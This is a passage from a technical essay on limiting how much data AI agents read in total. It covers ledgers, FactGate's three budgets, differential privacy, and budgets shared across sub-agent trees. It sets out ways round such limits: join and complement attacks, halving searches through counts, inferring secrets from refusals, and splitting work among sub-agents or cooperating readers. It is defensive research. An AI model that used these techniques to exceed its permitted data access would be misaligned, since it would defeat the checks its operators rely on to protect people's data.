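Of these limits, 100 costs the least. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 avoids 70 refusals, which saves $700, and adds $250 of exposure. Raising it from 100 to 200 saves only $200 and adds $500 of exposure. The 99th percentile of the legitimate runs is between 101 and 200 items, so a company that set its limit there without considering harm could set it too high.

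The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. The cheapest of the five limits is 200 if each exposed item costs $1, and 50 if each costs $50. The chance of an attack is even harder to estimate. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption the choice depends on. It also shows the value of reducing the cost of refusals. If staff can approve an extension in a few seconds, the company can justify a lower limit.

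Using several limits at once increases refusals. If limits on items, customers and data stores each refuse 1% of legitimate runs, together they refuse between 1% and 3%, depending on how many runs exceed more than one limit.

### How long a total lasts

A limit also needs a time period. The clerks at the French Polynesian land office consider how often someone asks as well as how many parcels they want. Al Khalil and colleagues point out that if an online register's limit had no time period, a reader who used up the allowance for an area would remain blocked there even if they returned years later with a legitimate need. They propose that the system periodically stop counting a few of each reader's oldest accesses. A long interval, such as three years, protects confidentiality but may make the register less useful, while an interval of an hour would make the limit almost pointless.

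The natural period for totaling an agent's data access is one task, but a company may want some totals to carry over between tasks. *PlanTwin* (2026) limited how much an agent could learn about each data object, and compared a budget that reset for every task with one that covered all 58 tasks. The single budget lowered the overall quality score only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because coding tasks kept returning to the same objects and used up their budgets. A company testing a long-lasting limit should therefore check each kind of work separately, since a small average loss can hide a large one in tasks that legitimately reuse data.

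## Ledgers that refuse the access crossing the limit

A limit protects data only if the access-control system enforces it before the agent has read too much. A check that keeps no record of earlier reads can't do this, so the system needs a ledger, a stored record of what a task has already read, to consult before each new access. The system uses the ledger to enforce the exposure budget, which is the most the task may read in total.

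The limit is simple to enforce for a tool that opens one account record at a time. The system lists the accounts the agent has opened, lets the agent reopen any of them, and refuses new ones once the list reaches the limit. Database queries are harder to limit because one query can return thousands of rows, two differently worded queries can return the same rows, and a summary can draw on rows it does not return.

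### A running count for each protected view

Motro and colleagues published a method for counting released rows in 1994, and Marks and colleagues, the same three researchers, closed two gaps in it in 1996. The database's owner defines each secret as a view, which is a stored query that picks out certain rows and columns of a table. The system then keeps four things:

- N, the number of rows in the view
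- T, the most rows of the view that one user may receive, which is less than N
- D, the number of rows that this user has received so far
- P, a condition that describes the rows this user has received

When a query arrives, the system does the following:

1. It checks whether the query could reveal anything in the view. If the view covers only room 103, for example, a query about room 102 cannot.
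2. It counts M, the number of rows in the view that the query would reveal and that P does not already cover.
3. If D + M is greater than T, it refuses the whole query.
4. Otherwise it releases the answer, adds M to D, and adds the query's condition to P with an "or".

If the owner has defined several views, the query has to pass the test for each of them.

Suppose the agency with the ten-entry telephone directory protects the list of division A staff who work in building 1. Three people are on it, C. Jones, B. Stevenson and R. Helmick, so N is 3. The agency sets T to 2. A caller then asks for the name, division and building of everyone who matches a condition:

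| Condition | People who match | M | D + M | Decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Room 305 | Stevenson | 1 | 1 | Release |
| Mail stop m202 | Jones, Stevenson | 1 | 2 | Release |
| Telephone x1234 | Jones, Johnson, Helmick | 1 | 3 | Refuse |
| Room 305 again | Stevenson | 0 | 2 | Release |

After the second request, P is "room 305 or mail stop m202". Three people match the third request, but M. Johnson, who works in building 3, is outside the view, and P already covers Jones. That leaves Helmick, who would bring the caller's total to three people from the list when the limit is two.

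The refusal also withholds Johnson's entry, which the caller is allowed to see. Marks and colleagues considered releasing part of the answer in such cases, but users could mistake a partial answer for a complete one. An agent might report that a fault affected two customers when it affected thirty. A system that shortens answers should therefore tell the agent that the answer is incomplete.

The method stores a description of the released rows instead of a list, so a query that releases 5,000 rows adds only one condition to P. But P is reliable only while the data stays the same. If a new employee moves into room 305, P covers that person too, although the caller has never seen the entry. Marks and colleagues assume a static database and leave updates to later work. A list of record numbers avoids this problem and takes little memory, as in the earlier example of 10,000 accounts.

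The published pseudocode also needs two corrections. It sets P to "true" at the start, which would mark every row as already released, so P has to start as "false". It also extends P for every view after each answered query, even views the query did not touch. A request for the room numbers in building 1, without names, would then mark everyone in the building as released, and later requests for their names would not count toward the limit.

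### Why a request for names alone has to count

In the 1994 version, a query counted against a view only if it covered all of the view's columns (here name, division and building). A column used in a query's condition counted as covered, since the caller already knew its value. Queries on fewer columns did not count, on the assumption that the owner had protected the smallest sensitive combination. This rule left two ways around the limit.

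In a join attack, the caller asks for the names of everyone in building 1 and then for the names of everyone in division A. Neither query covers all three columns, so D stays at 0. The names on both lists are Jones, Stevenson and Helmick, so the caller now has the entire view.

In a complement attack, the caller asks for the names of everyone in building 1 and gets five. The caller then asks who in building 1 belongs to division B and gets E. Brown and S. Sheets, then asks the same about division C and gets nobody. These last two queries don't count toward the limit because their conditions rule out division A. Removing Brown and Sheets from the five names leaves the same three people.

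Both attacks require the caller to match people across lists, which is possible only with the key, the column that uniquely identifies each row. Here the key is the name. The 1996 version therefore counts every query that returns the key toward the limit, unless the query's condition rules out the view. The request for the names in building 1 now has an M of 3, so the system refuses it. A query that returns telephone numbers without names still doesn't count. If a caller gets the same person's name in two queries, the system counts it once.

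The drawback is that the agency can no longer hand out the staff list for building 1, even though the list doesn't mention divisions. If the agency has to publish that list, complement attacks work again. Marks and colleagues propose widening the protected view to everyone in the building, so that queries about the other divisions also count. They add that a column with almost unique values may need to be treated as a key. In the sample directory, for example, only Helmick has mail stop m404.

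The method covers only a single table and conditions of the form "column equals value". A request for customers with bills over $1,000 would need a separate condition for every possible amount. The method also has no rule for averages and totals, which agents that write their own queries often request.

### Three budgets for one task

FactGate, the gateway that Wu built between agents and a company's reporting database, extends the ledger to joined tables, counts, sums and averages. A person approves the task and its budgets before the agent starts. The gateway then breaks every answer down into facts and counts three kinds:

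- Result facts are the values in the answer.
- Dependency facts are the rows and values behind the answer, including values used to select or group rows. Rows that the query examined and rejected do not count.
- Outcome facts are the conditions that the query tested, plus one fact for each distinct combination of a query and its result.

Each kind has its own budget because agents can read too much in different ways. An agent that copies a table page by page uses up its result budget. An agent that requests averages over millions of rows gets few values back but uses up its dependency budget. An agent that asks many narrow questions about the same rows may add almost nothing to either count but uses up its outcome budget.

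Wu illustrates the charges with a table of five rows and three columns: an identifier, a department and an amount. Three of the rows belong to department S. An agent asks for the identifier and amount of every row in that department, and the gateway charges:

- 6 result facts, because the answer has three rows with two values each
- 12 dependency facts, because each of the three rows contributes the row itself, the department value that the condition tested and the two values returned
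- 2 outcome facts, one for the condition "department is S" and one for the query with its result

Suppose the budgets are 6, 12 and 7, and the agent continues:

| Request | Result | Dependency | Outcome | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Identifier and amount in department S | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, 12, 2 |
| The same in two queries, one per column | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, 12, 4 |
| A page with two of the same rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6, 12, 5 |
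| The first query, limited to amounts over 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, 12, 7 |
| An exact repeat of the first query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6, 12, 7 |
| Rows in department T | – | – | – | Refused: 6, 12, 7 |

For each kind of fact, let K be the set of facts already in the ledger, F the set in the new answer and B the budget. The charge is |F \ K|, the number of facts in F that are not in K. The gateway releases the answer only if |K| + |F \ K| ≤ B for all three kinds.

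Because the gateway charges only for new facts, it doesn't charge an agent twice for the same data when the agent retries a failed request or rewords a question. Splitting a large query doesn't lower the charge either, because the pieces together contain the same facts as the whole. Wu tested this by fetching a six-row answer whole and then in pages, and also in the reverse order. The gateway charged 12 result facts and 18 dependency facts in both orders.

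These comparisons work because each task reads from a frozen snapshot of the data. The snapshot avoids the problem of the employee who moves into room 305, but it also leaves out any later changes to the database. A support agent checking whether a payment arrived this morning would need another source, and FactGate would not count what the agent read there.

### Charging before releasing

The gateway cannot work out the charge in advance, since it depends on which rows match. FactGate therefore runs the query but withholds the answer:

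1. The gateway checks that the task permits the query and whether it has already answered the same one.
2. It runs the query on the snapshot, together with a second query that identifies the facts behind the answer.
3. It encrypts the answer and stores it where the agent cannot retrieve it.
4. In a single database transaction, it compares the facts with the ledger, checks the three budgets and records the charge. A transaction takes effect completely or not at all.
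5. It makes the answer available to the agent.

If the gateway released the answer before step 4, a crash in between would leave the agent with data missing from the ledger. A crash after step 4 is less serious because the gateway can deliver the stored answer later without counting it again. The ledger may therefore list facts that the agent never received, but it includes every counted fact that the agent did receive.

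The transaction also keeps queries that arrive together from exceeding the budget. Without it, FactGate could approve two queries that each add a fact when the budget has room for only one. Before saving a new version of the ledger, FactGate checks whether another query has changed it in the meantime, and if so recalculates the charge. Wu sent groups of 10 and 50 simultaneous requests to a ledger with room for one more new answer, and FactGate allowed exactly one each time.

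Such collisions can also delay legitimate work. In tests with 50 simultaneous requests and plenty of budget, 76 of 600 requests failed even after the gateway retried each of them 16 times. The failed requests didn't use any of the budget. In a later test, all 600 succeeded when the client could resubmit each request up to three times.

### Which queries FactGate accepts and what they cost

FactGate has to trace every answer back to its facts, so it rejects any query for which it has no tracing rule, such as a query that contains another query or one with conditions joined by "or". Wu gave Claude a description of the available data and had it write one query for each of 40 reporting questions. FactGate accepted 22 of the 40 queries (55%).

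Wu wrote these questions after finalizing the set of queries that FactGate could handle. On an earlier set, which Wu had used to improve the system, FactGate accepted 28 of 40, so the lower figure is the better guide to new work. That figure still covers only first attempts, because Claude had no chance to rewrite the rejected queries, and Wu did not run the accepted ones to see whether they answered the questions.

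Of the 18 rejected queries, 11 used features that would fit the existing rules (such as a different way of writing dates), 6 would need new rules, and 1 was invalid because Claude had added prose to it. FactGate accepted none of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark for complex data analysis. It currently suits routine reports on prepared tables better than open-ended investigation.

Queries that were new to the ledger took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as the same queries sent directly to the database:

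| Query | Direct | Through FactGate | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 rows of 16 columns | 0.9 ms | 130 ms | 144 times |
| Three-row summary of 1.2 million facts | 30 ms | 2.5 s | 81 times |
| 100,000 rows of 16 columns | 174 ms | 3.8 s | 21.8 times |

The largest ratio is for a small query, where the fixed time for checks, encryption and receipts makes up most of the total. An extra 130 milliseconds hardly matters to an agent whose language model takes longer than that to write its next query. Wu considers delays of several seconds acceptable for batch jobs but not for interactive ones.

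Comparing an answer with the ledger and recording what it added took a median of 163 milliseconds when the ledger already held about a million facts and the answer added a million more. The whole response took 1.3 seconds, most of it spent working out which facts lay behind the answer.

Wu also tried a much simpler ledger, an ordinary table with one row per fact. It took 12.2 seconds for the same million new facts but 79 milliseconds for 10,000, compared with FactGate's 40. The table was faster than FactGate when the ledger already contained most of the answer. A company whose tasks read a few thousand items can therefore use a plain table as its ledger.

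Wu ran all these tests on one laptop-class computer. Preparing a snapshot takes time and storage, and Wu estimates that a billion facts would need hundreds of gigabytes. The approach is practical for tables of roughly 100,000 to a million rows.

### How agents responded to refusals

An agent that is refused access might give up or ask for less. Wu examined this in a pilot of 36 runs, in which a Claude coding assistant queried a ten-row table of expenses. In half of the runs, ordinary access control limited the agent to one department's rows and kept no count of what it accessed. In the other half, FactGate enforced budgets of 10 result facts, 18 dependency facts and 12 outcome facts. The agent was not told about the budgets.

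In the legitimate task, the agent had to list the department's receipts of 1,000 or more and count all of the department's receipts. It answered correctly in all nine runs under FactGate and all nine under ordinary access control. In every FactGate run, it first tried to list all the receipts, and the gateway refused. It then added the "1,000 or more" condition from its instructions and completed the task. The agent received a median of 6 distinct values under FactGate and 14 under ordinary access control, and took a median of five steps under both.

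This is encouraging, but the task stated exactly which receipts the agent needed. An agent searching for the cause of a billing fault may have no narrower query to use instead. Budgets can also block legitimate work that exceeds them only slightly. In a separate test, Wu ran a scripted reporting job with 23 authorised queries under a budget set beforehand. FactGate refused one query because the whole job needed 1.8% more dependency facts than the budget allowed.

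In the pilot's other task, Wu asked the agent to find the department's largest expense (1,910) using only counts. Under ordinary access control, the agent used 19 or 20 counts per run and typically narrowed the answer to a range less than 1 wide. Under FactGate, it got six counts. The first, a count of all rows, used one of the 12 available outcome facts, and the next five used two each, leaving one, which was too few for another count. The agent ended with a range 625 wide in seven runs and at least ten times wider in the other two. The gateway refused all 17 attempts that the agent made after its first refusals.

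### What answers and refusals still reveal

The counting task shows the main weakness of a ledger, which limits how many facts are released but not what someone can work out from them. If the largest expense is a whole number from 0 to 2,047, the agent can first ask how many expenses are at least 1,024. A count of zero means the largest is below 1,024, and any other count means it is 1,024 or more. Each such question halves the range, so k questions leave 2,048 / 2ᵏ possibilities, and 11 questions identify the largest expense.

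These questions add little to the result and dependency counts because they keep counting the same rows. Only the outcome budget stops them, and each question uses two outcome facts. Wu ran a scripted version of the attack under three budgets:

| Outcome budget | Questions answered | What the attacker learns |
|---:|---:|---|
| 8 | 4 | Between 1,792 and 1,919 |
| 12 | 6 | Between 1,888 and 1,919 |
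| 24 | 11 | Exactly 1,910 |

FactGate's default outcome budget is 128, which allows 64 questions. That is enough to recover any number that a computer stores in 64 bits.

A smaller budget reveals less but may also stop useful work. Wu simulated the attack and the 23-query reporting job at eight budget levels. The lowest level that allowed all 23 queries was twice the original, and it was also the lowest at which the attacker recovered the exact value. A budget large enough for useful work can therefore be too large to protect a secret, though the simulation covered only one job and one secret and can't show that every company faces this conflict.

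#### Combining statistics

Two statistics can reveal one person's data, as in the earlier example of the manager's salary. If the ten employees average $52,000 and the nine without the manager average $50,000, the manager earns 10 × $52,000 − 9 × $50,000 = $70,000. A rule that refuses averages over fewer than five people would allow both queries. A ledger that counted all ten salaries for the first average would not count them again for the second, so the only new dependency facts would be the values used to select the nine.

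Database researchers worked on this problem well before AI agents existed. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a 1989 survey by Adam and Wortmann, divides the defences into four approaches: conceptual methods, query restrictions, changes to the stored data and changes to the answers. It found no single method that prevented both exact disclosure, where someone learns a value, and partial disclosure, where someone only narrows it down. The phonebook method and FactGate both restrict queries.

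#### Learning from a refusal

A refusal can also reveal information. In the phonebook example, the caller has received Stevenson's and Jones's entries, so D has reached the limit of 2. The caller now asks for A. Long's telephone number. Long works in building 2 and is not in the protected view, so M is 0 and the system answers. When the caller then asks for Helmick's number, the system refuses, and the caller can conclude that Helmick works in division A in building 1, which the limit was supposed to keep secret.

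Marks and colleagues state that monitoring queries for the key gives a view "complete protection" against query-based attacks, although they accept that users may infer things from other knowledge. Their argument covers what a caller can assemble from the answers, but not what a caller learns when the system declines to answer.

FactGate has the same weakness, which Wu describes in detail. Each refusal for lack of budget reveals that the new facts in the answer would have exceeded the remaining budget. The gateway returns only an error code and counts every refused request towards a separate limit on requests, 128 per task by default, but an agent could still learn up to 128 yes-or-no answers this way. Successful answers also reveal how far they overlap with earlier ones, because the gateway reports how many new facts it charged for.

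Response times may also leak information. FactGate runs a query before deciding whether to release the answer, so a slow refusal might indicate a large answer. Wu analysed 762 refusals and could neither establish nor rule out such a link, partly because the queries involved at most 18 dependency facts.

A system can avoid leaking information through refusals if it decides whether to refuse using only the requests so far and the answers it has already given, not the data behind the new answer. The user could then have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. FactGate does not use this method, which researchers call simulatable auditing.

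A cap on customer accounts can work this way without any special design. If the support agent requests each customer's record by name, a refusal at the 21st reveals only that it has already opened 20. But if the agent requests "all customers with an overdue bill", a refusal reveals that there are more of them than its remaining allowance. The phonebook system could avoid its leak by counting every name a caller looks up toward the limit, whether or not the person is in the protected view, but callers would then reach the limit sooner.

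### Differential-privacy budgets

Differential privacy limits inference directly by adding random noise to answers. Its budget measures how much the answers can depend on any one person's data, rather than counting items.

Let X and X′ be two versions of a database that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the random procedure that produces an answer. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

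Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy loss. When it is small, each answer has almost the same probability whichever version is real, so seeing the answer reveals little about that person.

One person can change a count by at most 1, so the system can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is √2 / 0.1, or about 14. An error that large would make a count of 20 people useless but would hardly affect a count of 10,000.

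If separate answers have privacy losses ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. A company that sets a limit of 1 can therefore answer ten counting queries at 0.1 each and must then stop. More refined calculations give a smaller total for long series of queries, but the guarantee is slightly weaker.

The guarantee covers any way of combining the answers. Suppose a reader knows everyone else's data and thinks a particular customer is equally likely to have a certain illness or not. After answers with a total loss of 1, the odds that the customer has it can be at most e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), a probability of 73%. Noisy averages would therefore not reveal the manager's salary. Noisy counts would also make the search for the largest expense fail, because with an error of about 14, nobody could tell a count of zero from a count of one.

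Refusals also cause less trouble if the company fixes the loss for each query in advance, because the number of queries the agent has made, not the records, then determines when the budget runs out.

If the system adds fresh noise each time, an agent can ask the same question many times and average the noise away, so each repeat has to use up more of the budget. The system can instead store its first noisy answer and return it again without using any more of the budget. Wu reran an experiment with DProvDB, a database system with a differential-privacy budget that uses less of that budget when queries overlap. DProvDB answered up to 571 counts, while a basic method with the same budget answered 35.

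For comparison, Wu sent FactGate 60 queries, half of them exact repeats. It answered 37 and refused the other 23 after the result budget ran out. The repeats it answered used none of the budget. Wu does not use these numbers to rank the two systems, because one budget measures privacy loss and the other counts facts.

Differential privacy protects individuals but not facts about a whole group. The company in the billing example may want to hide the share of its customers who receive a discount. A noisy count over 10,000 customers, with an error of about 14, would reveal that share to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the company has to forbid the query to keep the share secret.

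It is also unsuitable for reading single records. To settle a billing dispute, an agent needs the exact amount on one customer's invoice. If bills range from $0 to $1,000, changing that customer's data could change the answer by $1,000, so even a loss of 1 would require noise with a scale of $1,000. An exact answer has no finite loss, because the system would return "$84.20" with probability 1 if that was the bill and probability 0 if it was not, and no value of ε satisfies the formula in both directions.

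The choice between the two kinds of budget therefore depends on the task. An agent can use noisy counts to estimate how many customers a billing fault affected, without opening any accounts. Correcting those customers' bills requires exact records, and a ledger can limit how many the agent opens. If one agent does both jobs, the differential-privacy guarantee no longer protects the customers whose records it has read.

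## Whose accesses are added together

A ledger can only limit the reads recorded in it, so a company has to decide which reads belong in the same ledger. This is easy when one agent does a whole job, but many agents hand parts of their work to sub-agents, which have their own instructions and often their own logs.

Suppose the support agent in the billing example leaves all the reading to six sub-agents. Each opens 200 account records and 10 of the other 60 items, so each reads 210 items and together they read the same 1,260 as before. That day the company's agents also settle 100 other disputes, each of which adds 13 new items (an account record and 12 invoices). The employee who started the excessive task also started 10 of the others, and the employee's team started 50, including those 10.

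| Total taken over | Items if the task had stayed in scope | Items actually read |
|---|---:|---:|
| One sub-agent's session | 15 at most | 210 |
| The task tree | 15 | 1,260 |
| The employee's tasks that day | 145 | 1,390 |
| The team's tasks that day | 665 | 1,910 |
| All support tasks that day | 1,315 | 2,560 |

A session is one continuous run of an agent. A task tree is a task together with all its subtasks and the sub-agents that work on any of them.

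The session is too narrow a unit. If the company applied its limit of 100 items to each session, the six sub-agents could read 600 items in total, and a count of the coordinating agent's own reads would include none of them. The total for the task tree gives the clearest signal, at 84 times the expected amount. In wider totals, ordinary work hides much of the excess, and the total for all support tasks is only about twice the expected amount. Wider totals can still reveal small excesses that recur. If each of 100 disputes involved five unneeded records, no single task would stand out, but the agents would have read 500 unneeded records.

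Adding up accesses for each agent also requires a way to tell whether two runs belong to the same agent. Tallam points out that this becomes harder as agents change their own instructions or receive updates. A task is easier to track because it has a recorded start and end.

### One ledger for the whole tree

Wu's FactGate uses one ledger for the whole tree. Each sub-agent's permission names the original task, and the gateway checks every answer against that task's ledger.

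Let A₁ to A₆ be the sets of items that the six sub-agents read, and let B be the budget. Separate ledgers enforce |Aᵢ| ≤ B for each sub-agent, which allows up to 6B items in total. A shared ledger enforces |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A₆| ≤ B, which counts an item once even if several sub-agents read it. B stays the same however many sub-agents there are, so delegating to more of them does not raise the total limit.

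A sub-agent can have a lower limit than the tree, but Wu compares that limit with the number of items the whole tree has read. If the tree may read 100 items and one sub-agent has a limit of 40, that sub-agent can only reread items already in the ledger once the tree has read 40, even if other agents read them all. This is safe, but a sub-agent that starts late may be unable to do its job.

Wu tested the ledger on 24 randomly generated trees of up to six tasks, with some requests arriving at the same moment. No tree exceeded its budget. The test sent sets of facts directly to the ledger and involved no agents. The prototype also requires a person to approve every subtask, so it does not yet support agents that create sub-agents on their own. Sharing a ledger slows large trees somewhat. One ledger handled 29 new queries a second, while four separate ones handled 66.

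FactGate gives each task its own limit on requests, 128 by default, so a tree of six tasks can receive up to 768 refusals. Because a refusal can reveal something about the data, a company may want to pool this limit across the tree as well. Two separately approved tasks have separate ledgers and together get twice the allowance, so it is up to the people who approve tasks to control how many someone can start.

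Some other designs pass a limit down the chain without adding up what the sub-agents do. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving an agent's identity and delegated permissions, writes a spending limit into each token but keeps no running balance. The software that runs the agents has to track the total.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, keeps each session's record outside the model, so nothing the model writes can reset it. Each sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted against it. Muruaga's budget measures potential damage, but the arithmetic is the same for items. If the limit is 100 and the parent has used 40, the sub-agent has at most 60 left. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never cause more damage than its parent, but the proof compares each sub-agent only with its own parent. Six sub-agents with 60 items each could read 360 in total, unless the system also adds their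 reads together.

### Dividing the allowance in advance

The coordinating agent's software can instead give each sub-agent a separate share of the access budget. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the shares add up to no more than the coordinating agent has left. If it has 100 items left, six sub-agents can get 16 each, with 4 left over. Each sub-agent can then read without checking a central ledger, but it may run out while another has items to spare, and an item that two sub-agents read counts twice.

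*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers a network failure that separates two sub-agents sharing one remaining unit of budget. Neither can find out whether the other has used it, so a sub-agent can keep working safely while cut off only if it has an allowance that nobody else can use.

Zhu and Wang also show how an ordinary fault can cause workers to exceed a correctly divided budget. Suppose a task may make two payments, and each of two workers may make one. The first worker pays. The second sends its request but gets no reply, so the software assumes the payment failed and gives the second worker's allowance to the first, which pays again. The delayed payment then goes through, bringing the total to three. Their solution is to count the allowance as used until there is proof that the request had no effect. A ledger for reads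 should do the same, since data can arrive after the software has stopped waiting for it.

### Combining what several agents read

A shared ledger can show that one sub-agent read the contracts and another read the chat transcripts. Whether a third may combine them is a separate question. Tallam calls the broader problem "authorization propagation", which means keeping permissions valid as agents retrieve data, delegate work and combine results. It has three parts:

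- **Transitive delegation:** how much of a person's authority each agent in the chain should receive. Passing on all of it gives agents more than they need, but an agent's own permissions may be too narrow for the job.
- **Aggregation inference:** whether data that the agents may read separately reveals something the requester may not know.
- **Temporal validity:** when to check permissions that can change during the work. A check at the start can miss a later restriction. Checking every read catches it but may stop the job halfway, and a check at the end may waste the work already done.

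Tallam represents a job as a graph, with agents' actions as points and the data passing between them as arrows. Suppose the agents may read the resources d₁ to dⱼ, and one agent combines them into a result r:

f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

Permission to read every dᵢ does not imply permission to see r. Database researchers faced the same question, but they could analyse the query, whereas f here is a language model whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The agents may also find new sources as they work, and the requester may not know which ones contributed to the answer.

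Tallam's main example is a due-diligence review in which an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. A coordinating agent splits the request into parts covering financial records, legal annexes and a memo from the review committee. The retrieval agent is allowed to enter the deal room but not the committee's restricted workspace, which holds the memo describing a possible liability. A synthesis agent then writes the summary.

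The coordinator may be allowed to delegate the search for annexes but not the search for the memo. The retrieval agent may be allowed to read two collections separately but not to combine them. The analyst may receive a partial summary, but the agents must not present it as complete. The whole review might use only a few documents, so a limit on volume would not enforce any of these restrictions.

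One of Tallam's seven requirements for a system that could handle such cases is that an organisation can write rules about which combinations of resources a person may receive, and that the system enforces them before returning a result. This check protects the data from the analyst, but the synthesis agent has already read it. To keep the sources apart from the start, the system has to check each read against the ledger for the whole tree. It can then refuse access to the second collection once any sub-agent has opened the first, much as the Chinese Wall does for one analyst. This works only for combinations that someone has thought to forbid, and Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

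Tallam also reports a fault in a working AI platform. The software failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, then silently continued with wider permissions. Engineers fixed it by making the request fail instead. A system with a shared ledger should likewise refuse a read when it cannot tell which task a sub-agent belongs to, rather than open a new ledger.

### Rules that the acting agent does not know

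An agent can break a rule without having access to the facts that make its action a violation. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call these cases "context-fragmented violations". Each action passes a check against the facts that the acting agent's own department holds, but the sequence of actions breaks a rule when all the departments' facts are considered.

In one example, a research agent records that it has fixed a bug in "Titan". A marketing agent reads the note and mentions the improvement in an email to customers. Only the research department's records show that Titan is a secret project. Marketing's records would be the same if Titan were public, so a check that used only those records would have to produce the same result whether or not Titan was secret. This argument resembles the one about checks without memory, except that the missing information is in another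 department instead of in the past.

Wu and Gong's system gives each agent a companion program that intercepts its messages and tool calls:

1. When the research agent sends the note, its companion attaches a signed token that identifies the source record and its restrictions.
2. The token stays with the information even if another agent rewords or summarises it.
3. Before the marketing agent sends the email, its companion asks the research department's companion whether information from that record may leave the company.
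4. The research companion answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, the marketing companion blocks the email.

The researchers tested this on 200 invented workflows involving 17 agents in seven departments. In 160 of them, the agents broke a rule, for example by combining harmless data fields to infer something sensitive. The other 40 were legitimate.

| Method | Violations caught | Share of blocked cases that were violations |
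|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword rules | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 judging one action at a time | 74% | 100% |
| Wu and Gong's system | 96% | 93% |

The last figure looks better than it is because only 40 of the test workflows, a fifth of the total, were legitimate. The published results imply that the system blocked about 11 of those 40, more than a quarter. In a separate study, 24 security and software professionals reviewed the system's decisions and estimated that it would block less than 2% of legitimate work.

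Wu and Gong also gave the workflows to eight models, telling each agent only its own department's rules. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini without the companion programs, and from 3.1% to 6.2% with them. The tools gave the agents no information about policy, so the rates without the companion programs mostly measure how cautious a model is when it does not know the rules, and do not measure how often models break rules they know.

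Checking with each source separately also cannot enforce a limit on the total. If six departments may each release 20 records and a task may read only 100, every department can correctly approve its own release while the task reads 120. Wu and Gong's prototype partly addresses this by adding up a risk score over the whole chain and blocking the action when the score reaches 0.7. They do not report how much that rule contributed.

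### Readers who might cooperate

A company can usually tell which sub-agents are working together. A public land register cannot know whether two strangers will share what they find. Al Khalil and colleagues therefore lower every reader's limit so that a group of a given size cannot complete a list either. In a zone of n parcels, with protection against x cooperating readers, each reader may look up

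k = ⌈n/x⌉ − 1

parcels, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since k is always less than n/x, the group learns fewer than n owners even if no two members look up the same parcel. For a zone of 12 parcels:

| Size of group resisted (x) | Limit for each reader (k) | Most the group can learn |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

This protection also restricts honest readers, because resisting groups of three means cutting the allowance of someone who works alone from 11 parcels to 3. When a zone has no more parcels than x, the formula gives an allowance of zero, so the researchers allow one lookup and accept weaker protection. On Maupiti, the island whose register they used for testing, setting x to 10 would leave about 91% of zones with less protection than intended.

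A less strict version treats readers as possible colluders only after they have read heavily in one area. A new parameter, z, sets how many steps the area extends from a parcel through its neighbours, and another, y, sets the number of zones in that area where a reader may exceed the low limit. With x = 3 and y = 2, a reader could look up 11 parcels in each of two 12-parcel zones but only 3 in any other zone nearby. Someone interested in one street would rarely notice the restriction, but a group could learn every owner in those two zones. Raising y gives honest readers more freedom, while raising z makes the rule stricter and slower to check.

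Adding accesses together requires recognising the same reader again. French Polynesia's land office thought a strict login would discourage people and considered internet addresses sufficient. Al Khalil and colleagues accept that a system relying on addresses will deter casual misuse but not a determined attacker. A company that gives its agents their own identities can recognise them more reliably. It can also use a shared ledger for agents it knows are cooperating, instead of giving each one a small fixed share.

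### When one reader blocks another

Pooling has the opposite drawback, because one user's reads can block another's. Al Khalil and colleagues discuss a 2003 scheme by Staddon that stops anyone from reading the last item of a sensitive set once many users have together read all the others. A user who has read nothing can therefore be refused because of what other people read. Chen and Wei later designed a version to stop a malicious user from blocking everyone else in this way. Al Khalil and colleagues rejected Staddon's approach for the land register because it would hide the owner of at least one parcel from every user.

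This objection is fairly weak within a task tree. If one sub-agent uses up the budget on irrelevant accounts, the task has gone wrong and should probably stop. A company that wants the useful part to finish can reserve 15 of the 100 items for the sub-agent that settles the dispute and let the others share the remaining 85.

The objection is much stronger when the total covers a whole team, because one employee's careless agent could stop everyone's work. Having a person investigate a high team total makes more sense than automatically refusing every further read.

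### Resets and stored memory

In Al Khalil and colleagues' gradual reset for the land register, the system removes up to t lookups older than T from each reader's history at every interval T. If T is a year and t is 3, a reader who has used up the allowance regains at most three lookups a year. The sale of a parcel doesn't remove a lookup from the history, even though the name the reader saw is then out of date, because removing it could let a blocked reader learn about other parcels in the zone.

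Wu's ledger starts from zero with each new task, but many agents also store notes in memory for later tasks. Suppose the support agent settles 100 disputes a day, each for a different customer, and saves a note about each one. Every task stays within its scope, but after 100 days the agent could hold notes on all 10,000 customers, which no single task's total would show.

The company can delete the notes after each task, but the agent then loses whatever was useful in them. Or it can treat memory as another data store, so that loading a note about a customer counts as reading that customer's record. Each note must then identify the records it came from, as Wu and Gong's tokens do. Sub-agents' memory needs the same treatment. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), sub-agents inherit limits on memory, tools and budgets.

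Stored memory also affects designs that count by session. Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot act across sessions, but an agent's notes from one session can influence the next. A company that relies on session totals therefore has to clear memory between sessions or control what the agent carries over.

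## Reducing later permissions as access accumulates

Refusing an agent's next read protects data it has not yet received, but the agent still holds everything it has already read. A support agent blocked from reading more than 100 account records can still email those 100. A system can also restrict what the agent may do next as the total it has read grows.

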